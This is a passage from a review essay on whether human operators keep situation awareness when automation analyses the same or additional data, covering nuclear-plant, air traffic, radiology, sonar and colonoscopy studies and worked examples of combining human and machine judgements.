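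Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, describe an experiment in which licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, under four conditions from manual to highly automated procedures. They report that awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as expected.

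### The replies

Wickens and colleagues answered with five objections. The most damaging is that the computerised procedures kept working in the simulator, where the fault was a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system that failed to close. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself fails, so it would be no surprise if a working aid helped crews handle a broken valve. This objection seems right about performance, but it is a weaker answer to the result on awareness, because according to the theory operators lose awareness while the automation is still working.

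Wickens and colleagues object to the awareness measure, a questionnaire after each scenario that asked operators which plant parameters had been important. They note that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The questionnaire may therefore have measured general knowledge of the plant, whereas SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew the valve's state at that moment. Jamieson and Skraaning had already replied in their talk that questionnaire scores changed with the scenario, as scores on an awareness measure should. But different scenarios can make different parameters important, so the scores could change whether or not operators followed the parameters' values.

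Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews in each counterbalanced condition were enough to show that an effect is absent, and noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own views. Crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and this result was statistically clearer than the rise in awareness (F = 5.12 against 2.68, with the same degrees of freedom). Self-ratings are poor evidence of awareness, but these deserve some weight because people can usually tell when they are struggling to carry out a procedure.

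In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the five points and kept their sceptical conclusion. They suspect the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. They later addressed the dispute about what had failed in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. Much automation depends on sensors and equipment that can fail while the automation itself works as designed. An experiment in which an aid suddenly stops working does not cover this kind of failure.

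According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, accepts that the experiments conflict and wants research in more realistic settings, but he would refine the models instead of abandoning them. He considers them convenient and thinks designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model that predicts poorly could mislead designers of dangerous plants. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

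Neither side has strong evidence about awareness itself. The meta-analysis reported a loss (p = .049), and the nuclear experiment reported a gain (p = .05). The first result comes mostly from students, and the second comes from a questionnaire that may not have measured awareness of the current situation. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the student results can't be applied to control rooms with confidence, but licensed operators may still lose awareness when tasks are automated.

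### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested both sides of the boundary with a much larger sample than most earlier experiments. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic and prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones needed action. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

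Each student faced 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. Both kinds of automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six, which the student had to find and resolve unaided. Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, about half a standard deviation, but were not significantly less likely to resolve them. Students with the highlighting raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely.

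This supports the claim that people recover faster if the machine leaves the action to them, but it does not show why. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, and the students with the highlighting may have been faster because they had spent 90 minutes practicing resolving conflicts by hand. One system helped with acquisition and analysis and the other carried out the action, so the experiment also cannot show whether the delay would appear with a system that only recommended what to do.

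The experiment also had no group that worked without automation throughout. The students with highlighting did better than those with automatic resolution, but they may still have done worse than they would have with no help. An experiment would need that third group to show that information automation leaves an operator's abilities intact.

Students were less likely to resolve a conflict the automation missed when they had recently reported a higher workload or more fatigue than was usual for them. This complicates the usual explanation that automation causes harm by leaving people with too little to do, which predicts more misses when workload is low. Higher trust in the automation was also associated with better detection, whereas complacency would predict worse. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that people responded more slowly as their trust rose, but the new one did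 not replicate this. Among students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, the more engaged ones responded faster to those it missed, which does fit the idea of passive watching.

Six failures in 90 minutes is also far more than a working controller would expect. People tend to handle a machine's first failure badly and later ones better, because they have learned to look for them. Experiments with repeated failures may therefore underestimate how badly people respond when a system fails for the first time in years.

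In this experiment the map, flight paths, altitudes and speeds stayed on the screen in both conditions, so missing data cannot explain why some students recovered more slowly. The nuclear crews presumably had the control room's ordinary instruments as well as the computerised procedures. The 2014 meta-analysis ranked machines by function and level, without recording whether operators could inspect the data the machines used. Its boundary therefore separates analysing from choosing, and operators in experiments on either side may or may not have been able to check the machine's inputs.

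## Does awareness survive when the machine analyses the same inputs as the human?

When the operator and the machine share the same inputs, she can inspect all the data the machine used. It therefore seems reasonable to expect her to keep most of her awareness, at least if the machine only analyses the data and leaves the decision to her.

### The argument and its assumptions

When the machine analyses the same raw data that the operator sees, she can read the data herself and form a separate view. If her view differs from the machine's output, the difference must lie in how the data were interpreted, and she can go back to the data to look for the cause. If the machine fails, she still has the raw data on her screen.

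Suppose the software on the early-warning aircraft labels a track "routine patrol" based on its speed, height and past route, all of which the operator can call up. She sees that the tracked aircraft is flying much lower than it did yesterday and doubts the label. She can't tell from these inputs how much weight the program gave to height, but she doesn't need to know that to question the label.

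Few people seem to have stated this argument in full. It is more often implicit in the hope that a person and a machine will catch each other's errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, mentions that hope and warns that recent studies question it. The nearest explicit version is in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis by Sánchez (2026). Sánchez suggests that software helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it points to a particular place, which the doctor can easily check by looking. This hypothesis is about performance and does not mention awareness, and Sánchez says nobody has tested it.

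The argument assumes that the operator looks at the data, has time to interpret them, keeps the skill to do so, and is not influenced by seeing the machine's answer first. Medical scans and sonar images are good for testing these assumptions because the person and the software analyse the same image.

### Wrong answers on a visible image

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it with 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. As Sánchez describes the experiment, each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

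*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, examined a similar question using brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI findings. Some of the AI findings marked harmless features.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, with a right and then a wrong suggestion | Aneurysm-free scans rated unremarkable, first unaided and then with a false AI finding |
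|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Every radiologist in the mammography experiment could see the whole image, yet even the most experienced group followed wrong suggestions often enough to get more than half of the images with such suggestions wrong. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that the higher accuracy figures come from images with correct advice. The fall in accuracy therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Software in clinical use would also be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

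The aneurysm study did compare false findings with unaided reading, and the false findings did not sway its most experienced readers. The shared-inputs argument predicts this result for people with enough skill, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

The effect is smaller in later studies but persists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a 2026 study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice on mammograms in about a third of cases. The sonographers' review describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

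People may do this with any adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from software as a wrong one from a radiologist. So automation bias doesn't require unquestioning trust in machines. Seeing any answer before forming her own may influence how an operator interprets the data.

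### Looking at the image without finding the cancer

Unlike a wrong mark, a missing mark doesn't show the reader where to check. Patterson and Kunar's experiments on unflagged cancers had no unaided condition and no professional readers, but an eye-tracking study from Nottingham had both.

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with commercial software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, published in July 2026. The software missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers found a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the software.

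On the cancers that the software missed, detection fell by almost half, but readers' gaze changed much less. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47 (about 6% fewer), and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56 (about 4% shorter). Many readers were presumably still looking at the image without finding the cancer. They may have looked at the cancer and failed to recognise it, or noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Average fixation figures don't show which happened.

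The readers handled false marks better. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the software had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when unaided. This could support the idea that marks are easy to check, but it could also reflect the suspicion score out of 100 that the software displayed beside each mark. In one example, the marks scored 10 and 35, and the number of readers making a false recall fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case they were following the software here as well.

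*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift of attention. With AI support, the 12 radiologists who read 150 examinations distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones more accurately. They also looked at lesions for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered less of the breast, 9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which seems right when the software has marked the correct places.

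The coverage figure also weakens the first assumption, because even unaided, these radiologists looked directly at only about a ninth of the breast. Peripheral vision takes in more than that, and experts know where to look, but having access to all of X does not mean taking it all in. The National Academies report makes a related point about teams, that it is not enough for some members to have information if the person who needs it does not.

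### What a successful trial can tell

Software that marks suspected cancers can help readers find more cancers overall even when it makes them much worse at finding the ones it leaves unmarked. If the software misses ten cancers in every hundred and readers behave as they did in Nottingham, they find about 3.2 fewer of those ten than they would have unaided. They still find more cancers overall if the marks raise detection among the other ninety by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

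The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden suggests that the overall balance can be favourable. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate risk scores and two read high-risk ones, and that the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

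Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include many that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore showed that AI support was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

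The MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence about patients than any of the reading experiments, but it measures detection rather than awareness. It also can't separate the effect of the marks from that of sorting the examinations. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting gives a reader a list with more cancers than usual, which may shift her threshold without her noticing. The trial did not test how the radiologists would have read the same images if the software had gone down.

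### Mines on the seafloor

In a study outside medicine, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 novices look for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half of the images contained a mine. In some blocks of trials, an automated recogniser drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. The recogniser had two settings and was right on 83% of images at each. The first gave false alarms on 12% of empty images and missed 22% of mines, and the second gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

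Participants were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and, with practice, on 84% in a later one. With the recogniser, they were right on 81% and 82%. At the setting with more false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than they had been in the later unaided block.

An aid about as accurate as its user should have helped. At the first setting, a rectangle appeared on 78% of the images with mines and 12% of those without, so a rectangle multiplies the odds of a mine by 6.5 (78/12) and its absence divides them by 4 (88/22). In the standard model of signal detection, a person who is right 84% of the time alone would be right about 90% of the time with the aid if she adjusted her threshold to match these odds and her errors were independent of the recogniser's. Participants scored eight or nine percentage points lower than that. Some of the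 gap may come from overlapping errors, since a rock that looks like a mine can fool both the person and the recogniser, but participants probably also gave the rectangles too much or too little weight.

The experiment also shows that an aid can influence people's decisions. The half of the participants who did not know which setting was in use reported mines more readily when the recogniser did, although the proportion of images with mines never changed. Those who knew the setting hardly changed how readily they reported mines, but knowing it did not make them significantly better at finding them. Knocton and colleagues warn that trained sonar operators would probably spot the recogniser's errors sooner than novices.

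### When checking takes as much work as doing

A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a second or two, but the time adds up. In the Nottingham study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Checking a whole diagnosis is much harder. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4, worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had the same case descriptions as the model, so they could in principle have checked every step of its reasoning. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, and that others may have written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

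Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. People gain more by accepting a better model's answers, but those answers aren't necessarily easier to check.

In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI could consult a language model's suggestions on six cases. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though the physicians could see each case themselves and had learned about the technology's weaknesses. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

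### Does it help to judge first?

If seeing the machine's answer first is part of the problem, delaying it is an obvious remedy. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. The most direct support is Kunar's experiment, in which people missed fewer cancers if they searched each mammogram before the markers appeared. Gommers and her colleagues were still comparing AI output shown at once with output shown on request when their paper appeared, according to its publisher, the radiology society RSNA.

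A person who judges a case first can still defer to the machine afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. In fairly even proportions, they changed grades because the software had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or for unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software. Designers hope the software will help trainees see what they missed, whereas trust alone gives them a new answer, or more certainty, without a better understanding of the image.

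A stricter arrangement keeps the human and machine judgements separate. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The radiologists had to search the whole image because they had no marks to follow. However, they spent as much time reading as before, and saving that time is often the reason for buying the software.

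### Does the skill last?

The argument also assumes that the operator could take over if the machine failed. In the sonar experiment, participants performed best in the later unaided block, after the researchers had told them the recogniser needed recalibrating. But these were novices still learning the task over a single session, and loss of skill would probably take months.

In colonoscopy, software can analyse the same live video that the doctor watches and draw a box around possible polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, using 1,443 procedures performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence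 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Sánchez treats this as an early signal. The study was retrospective and compared different patients in different months, so the mix of cases, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution. Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled.

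A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, without the software, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rate did not change significantly among the six experienced endoscopists (28.3%, then 26.7%, then 27.2%). Among the seven with less experience, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their initial rate.

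The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other procedures when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. That would be reassuring about skill, but less so about operators who switch between aided and unaided work or whose machine fails without warning mid-shift.

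The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. Three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

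Learning with a machine might even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with the software later did better when working independently. The study included six endoscopists, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that assistance always erodes ability.

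### When the claim holds

None of these studies used a direct measure of awareness such as SAGAT. They measured detection, gaze, grades or confidence, so any conclusion about awareness is indirect. In a useful experiment, researchers would interrupt radiologists partway through a reading and ask them about parts of the image that the software had left unmarked.

The evidence so far doesn't support the general claim that operators stay aware of a situation because they have the same inputs as the machine. Shared inputs let an operator form her own understanding, but she still has to build it from the data. The claim is most plausible for an experienced operator who records her own judgement before she sees the machine's, and can then check its output against the data in much less time than the full task would take. She also needs enough time to search where the machine has marked nothing,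 and probably regular work without it. If she sees the machine's answer first and checks only its marks, she may know little more about the rest of the image than if the machine had hidden it.

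## What changes when the machine sees more than the human?

The argument for shared inputs relied on the operator being able to go back to the data whenever she doubted the machine. She cannot do that if the machine has also used data that she does not have or cannot take in. This data can alert her to things she would never have found on her own, but it also makes the machine harder for her to check.

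### Four kinds of extra input

A machine may receive sensor data that its operator doesn't. On the early-warning aircraft, software might combine the aircraft's own radar with readings from a distant ship, then label each track. The operator sees her radar tracks and the labels, but not the ship's readings. Her screen could in principle show those too, unless secrecy or a slow data link prevents it. People also have information that software lacks. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that a doctor can see how ill a patient looks and a judge can talk to the defendant, while software usually has no record of either.

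A machine may also process more data than a person can read in the time available, even when the person has access to all of it. A doctor can open any of the 50,000 images from a capsule camera, but she cannot study them all. The same data can therefore be shared inputs for an analyst with a week and extra inputs for a watch officer with two minutes. For operations that are too fast or too large to manage by hand, the National Academies committee did not expect people to step in before an error occurs. At best, they might switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

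The machine also has the advantage of longer records. Software can compare today's track with every flight on the same route in the past three years, while the operator remembers a few weeks of them. She can look up the older flights if the system stores them. She cannot look up the past cases behind a machine-learning model's output, because training turns them into numerical weights and the model keeps no list of which cases contributed to a particular output. But people draw on a lifetime of varied experience, as Rastogi and colleagues note, whereas a model typically learns from many examples of one task, each with a fixed and limited set of facts.

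In the last kind, the operator and the software have the same image, but the software can respond to patterns in it that people do not perceive. The best-known example comes from chest X-rays.

### Race in an X-ray

Radiologists long assumed they could not tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from datasets the models had not trained on.

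The researchers found no ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The models did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They also kept working after the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was visible, and they still beat chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, also tested three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, on 480 X-rays. The radiologists identified sex fairly well but were barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier added to a general chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The comparison was uneven, because the classifier learned from labelled examples while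 the radiologists were deliberately given no practice. The results show that experienced radiologists do not notice race in X-rays, though perhaps some could learn to.

Later work suggests that much of the signal may have little to do with the body. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that technical settings, such as the X-ray view, contribute a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes the models' success largely to non-biological factors. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that models relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and that tight cropping reduced their accuracy almost to chance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, and its models did not transfer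 well between institutions. But Gichoya and colleagues had found that the X-ray signal persisted within a single hospital and a single type of equipment, so technical differences may not explain all of it.

A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognise diseases, taking several precautions against bias, and then measured how well its internal representation predicted race. It did so only weakly, with an AUC of 0.64 on one dataset and 0.62 on another. In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that their model's rate of missed disease varied more across demographic groups than radiologists' did. They suspect that the demographic information the model encoded was partly responsible.

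A pattern that people cannot see can be real and still be a poor guide to the patient's illness. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists diagnostic models that relied on chest drains, skin markings or the make of the scanner. A radiologist can see a chest drain if she thinks to look for it, but if the pattern is invisible to her, she cannot tell whether the software is responding to early disease or to the scanner that produced the image.

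### When the operator's data cannot settle the question

The difference between shared and extra inputs is easy to write down. Let W again be the state of the world and X the data the operator can see, and let Z be the extra inputs. The machine's output is then

M = f(X, Z)

When the operator and the machine receive the same image, X represents the patterns a person can perceive and Z represents the rest. The machine's training cases affect the function f, not Z, but the operator cannot inspect them either.

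With shared inputs, the output can add nothing to X, just like the machine's summary earlier, so I(W;M|X) = 0. With extra inputs, the limit is

I(W;M|X) ≤ I(W;Z|X)

The right-hand side is the information about the world that Z adds to X. The output can give the operator some or all of this information, which they could not have found in X however long they studied it. It may give them none if the program uses Z badly or if Z only repeats what X already shows.

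Suppose the software labels a track "hostile" although its speed, height and route look like those of an airliner. The label is right if the distant ship detected the aircraft's targeting radar. But the ship may have picked up a signal from another aircraft nearby, or the program may have combined good readings wrongly. The operator's screen looks the same in all three cases. She can use X to judge how unusual it would be for such an aircraft to be hostile, and she may reasonably doubt the label for that reason. But she cannot tell from X whether the label came from real evidence in Z or from an error.

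She therefore has to judge the machine instead of checking the situation. She needs to know how often its labels are right for aircraft like this one, which the radar picture doesn't show. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make a similar point about human-machine teams in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. No one can tell whether a team did better than the person or the machine alone until the right answers are known, so that comparison cannot guide the decision itself. They argue that past success can still be part of the evidence that the team's process is reliable, and so a reason to accept its output.

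A track record has weaknesses as evidence about a single case. Ferrario and colleagues note that little is known about how stable such results are when the software changes or its users learn, and that a good average can hide failures in particular subgroups. Even if the machine has been right about 95% of airliners and fighters, the operator has little reason to trust its label on a type of drone it has seldom encountered, and she may not know that the machine has little experience with that type.

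To use the label well, she needs awareness of the machine, including what data it has and how reliable those data are. The National Academies committee considered this awareness critical to overseeing AI, but found that research still lacked good methods for improving it. The committee also warned that people and AI systems can easily form mismatched pictures of a situation because they have different sensors and interpret information differently.

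### One contact, two readings

An invented example shows how much the relation between the machine's data and the operator's matters. Suppose 10% of contacts are hostile. The machine labels 90% of hostile contacts "hostile", but also 10% of friendly ones. The operator, judging from her own screen, would label 80% of hostile contacts "hostile", and 20% of friendly ones.

Before anyone examines a contact, the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 9. The machine is nine times as likely to label a contact "hostile" when it is hostile as when it is friendly (90/10), so that label raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

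Now the operator looks for herself. If her errors are unrelated to the machine's, her reading multiplies or divides the odds that the contact is hostile by 4 (80/20). The chance rises to 80% if she also reads the contact as hostile and falls to 20% if she reads it as friendly. Statisticians call such readings independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the contact is hostile, one reading doesn't help predict the other.

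Her reading may instead be only a noisier version of the machine's. For example, she would have the same rates of 80% and 20% if she matched the machine's reading seven times in eight and gave the opposite answer otherwise. Her reading then adds no information once the machine's label is known, and the chance stays at 50% whether she agrees or not.

People who see the machine's answer first often fall between these two cases. For example, an operator might adopt the machine's label half of the time and judge independently the other half.

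| Operator's reading after the machine's "hostile" label | Independent | Noisier version of the machine's | Adopts the label half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Friendly | 20% | 50% | 20% |

Her agreement is now much weaker evidence, although she may feel just as sure. If she does not realise how often she adopted the label, she will treat a 60% chance as 80%. This mistake, treating overlapping evidence as independent, is called correlation neglect. Her disagreement is as informative as before, because she can disagree only when she has made her own judgement.

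The machine's extra inputs tend to make the operator's agreement more informative, because two readings from different data are less likely to share errors. They also make disagreement harder to resolve. When her reading is a noisier version of the machine's, a disagreement means she has misread data they both have, and looking again more carefully should usually reveal the mistake. When the machine also has Z, looking again may improve her reading of X but cannot show her what was in Z, so she is left with a one-in-five chance that a harmless-looking aircraft is hostile.

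Real cases seldom fit either column neatly. The machine usually uses X as well as Z, so some of its errors will overlap with the operator's. Even two readers of the same image make different mistakes. The important factor is how the errors are related, and different inputs are only one way to separate them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on forecasting tasks and found that their errors were not naturally related to human errors in the way that reliable joint gains require. Prompts meant to make the models err in different places from people had little effect.

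The operator also has to know the machine's error rates. If it wrongly labelled 30% of friendly contacts "hostile" instead of 10%, an aircraft with that label would have a 25% chance of being hostile rather than 50%, even though nothing about the aircraft or her screen had changed.

### Eighteen hostile contacts

Extra inputs can also help in the same example. Of 1,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the operator working alone would read 20 of those as friendly. If the machine's errors are independent of hers, it labels 18 of the 20 "hostile", which may be her only reason to look at them again. These may be aircraft that behave exactly like airliners on her radar but show signs of being hostile on a sensor elsewhere. More training or a better radar display would not help her find them, because the evidence is not in her data.

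The machine also mislabels as hostile 72 friendly contacts that the operator reads correctly, so the 18 hostile ones arrive in a group of 90. If she overrules the machine whenever her own screen shows nothing wrong, she misses all 18, and the extra sensor can only confirm what she already suspects. If she always defers to the machine, she treats 72 harmless aircraft as threats. On these figures, she should defer if missing a hostile contact is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That may be sensible, but she can decide it from the error rates and the harm each error does, without understanding anything more about the aircraft.

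Some evidence suggests that machines find useful information that experts do not report. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models. They checked both against blood tests for heart strain or damage. Although the radiologists and models had the same images, the reports and each model's predictions contained useful information that the other lacked. The radiologists may have noticed some signs and left them out, since they did not write the reports to predict blood tests.

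### Combining what each side knows

Researchers call a human-machine team complementary if it performs better than either the person or the machine alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying two sources of complementarity: one side may have information that the other lacks (information asymmetry), or may be better at using it (capability asymmetry). But Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that on average teams did worse than the better of their two members.

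Rastogi and colleagues simulated information asymmetry with ten features that contributed equally to an outcome, plus random noise. The "human" and the "machine" were both simple statistical models. They shared some features, and each had the same number of private ones. The researchers then found the best weighted average of the two predictions for each case. The best result usually drew on both predictions when the models shared few features. When they shared many, it was more often best to use one prediction and ignore the other.

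A weighted average is not always the best way to combine private information, though. In this set-up, every feature and the noise have a variance of 1, so we can work out the mean squared error of two simple rules by hand.

| Features that both sides have | Either side alone | Average of the two predictions | Sum of the two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 |

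When the human and the machine share no features, each predicts from five of the ten and misses the other five, for an error of 5 + 1 = 6, where the 1 is noise. Averaging the two predictions halves the contribution of each. Adding them uses all ten features and leaves only the noise. But if the two share eight features, adding counts those eight twice and produces an error of 9, far worse than the error of either prediction alone. An operator therefore needs to know how much the machine's data overlap with hers to combine its answer with her own.

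*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a model in which people misuse overlapping information. In this model, a team can do better than both of its members only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes so good that the person should step aside. More overlap narrows the range between these two points. When the overlap is low, even a weak AI can help. In a second simulation by Rastogi and colleagues, the human had nine of the ten features and the machine had one. The machine predicted poorly by itself, but the joint prediction improved as the machine's feature became more informative.

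Real people do not combine information this well. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. Four were easy to understand, such as living area and year of construction. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. Participants guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI prediction. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four understandable ones. Added noise made the six-feature model about as accurate as the four-feature model, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

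The model with the two extra features reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points, and the model without them reduced it by 5.96. This fits the idea that information people lack is more useful to them, but the difference is only 0.28 points. The researchers estimated that someone who made the best use of both the human guess and the AI prediction would have gained about 2.6 points more from the first model than from the second.

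Even the small difference seems to depend on how the researchers presented the predictions. Some participants saw highlights on the features that gave the model information people tended to miss. With these highlights, the first model reduced error by 6.94 points and the second by 5.31. Without them, the first model reduced error by about 5.9 points, with or without a standard explanation. If the groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that the second model reduced error by roughly 6.3 points without highlights. The extra information may therefore have given people no advantage unless it was highlighted.

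The participants could also see the numbers for both disguised features but did not know what the numbers meant. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where the machine finds patterns people cannot perceive than to one where it has sensor data they cannot see. Guo and colleagues built the advantage into the task as a proof of concept, and call for tests in which the person or the machine has truly private information.

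Their analysis of an earlier deepfake experiment also suggests that people leave much of a machine's information unused. More than 5,000 people judged whether videos were genuine. AI predictions for the same videos captured about 65% of the available information, while people's unaided judgements captured about 15%. After people saw the AI predictions, their judgements captured only about 30%.

Sometimes the person has information that the machine lacks. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) studied people who made predictions with an algorithm that lacked some relevant facts, which the paper calls unobservables. Prompting participants to think about these facts changed how they combined them with the algorithm's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. To use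 such a fact well, a person must know that the machine lacks it and judge how much to adjust the machine's answer.

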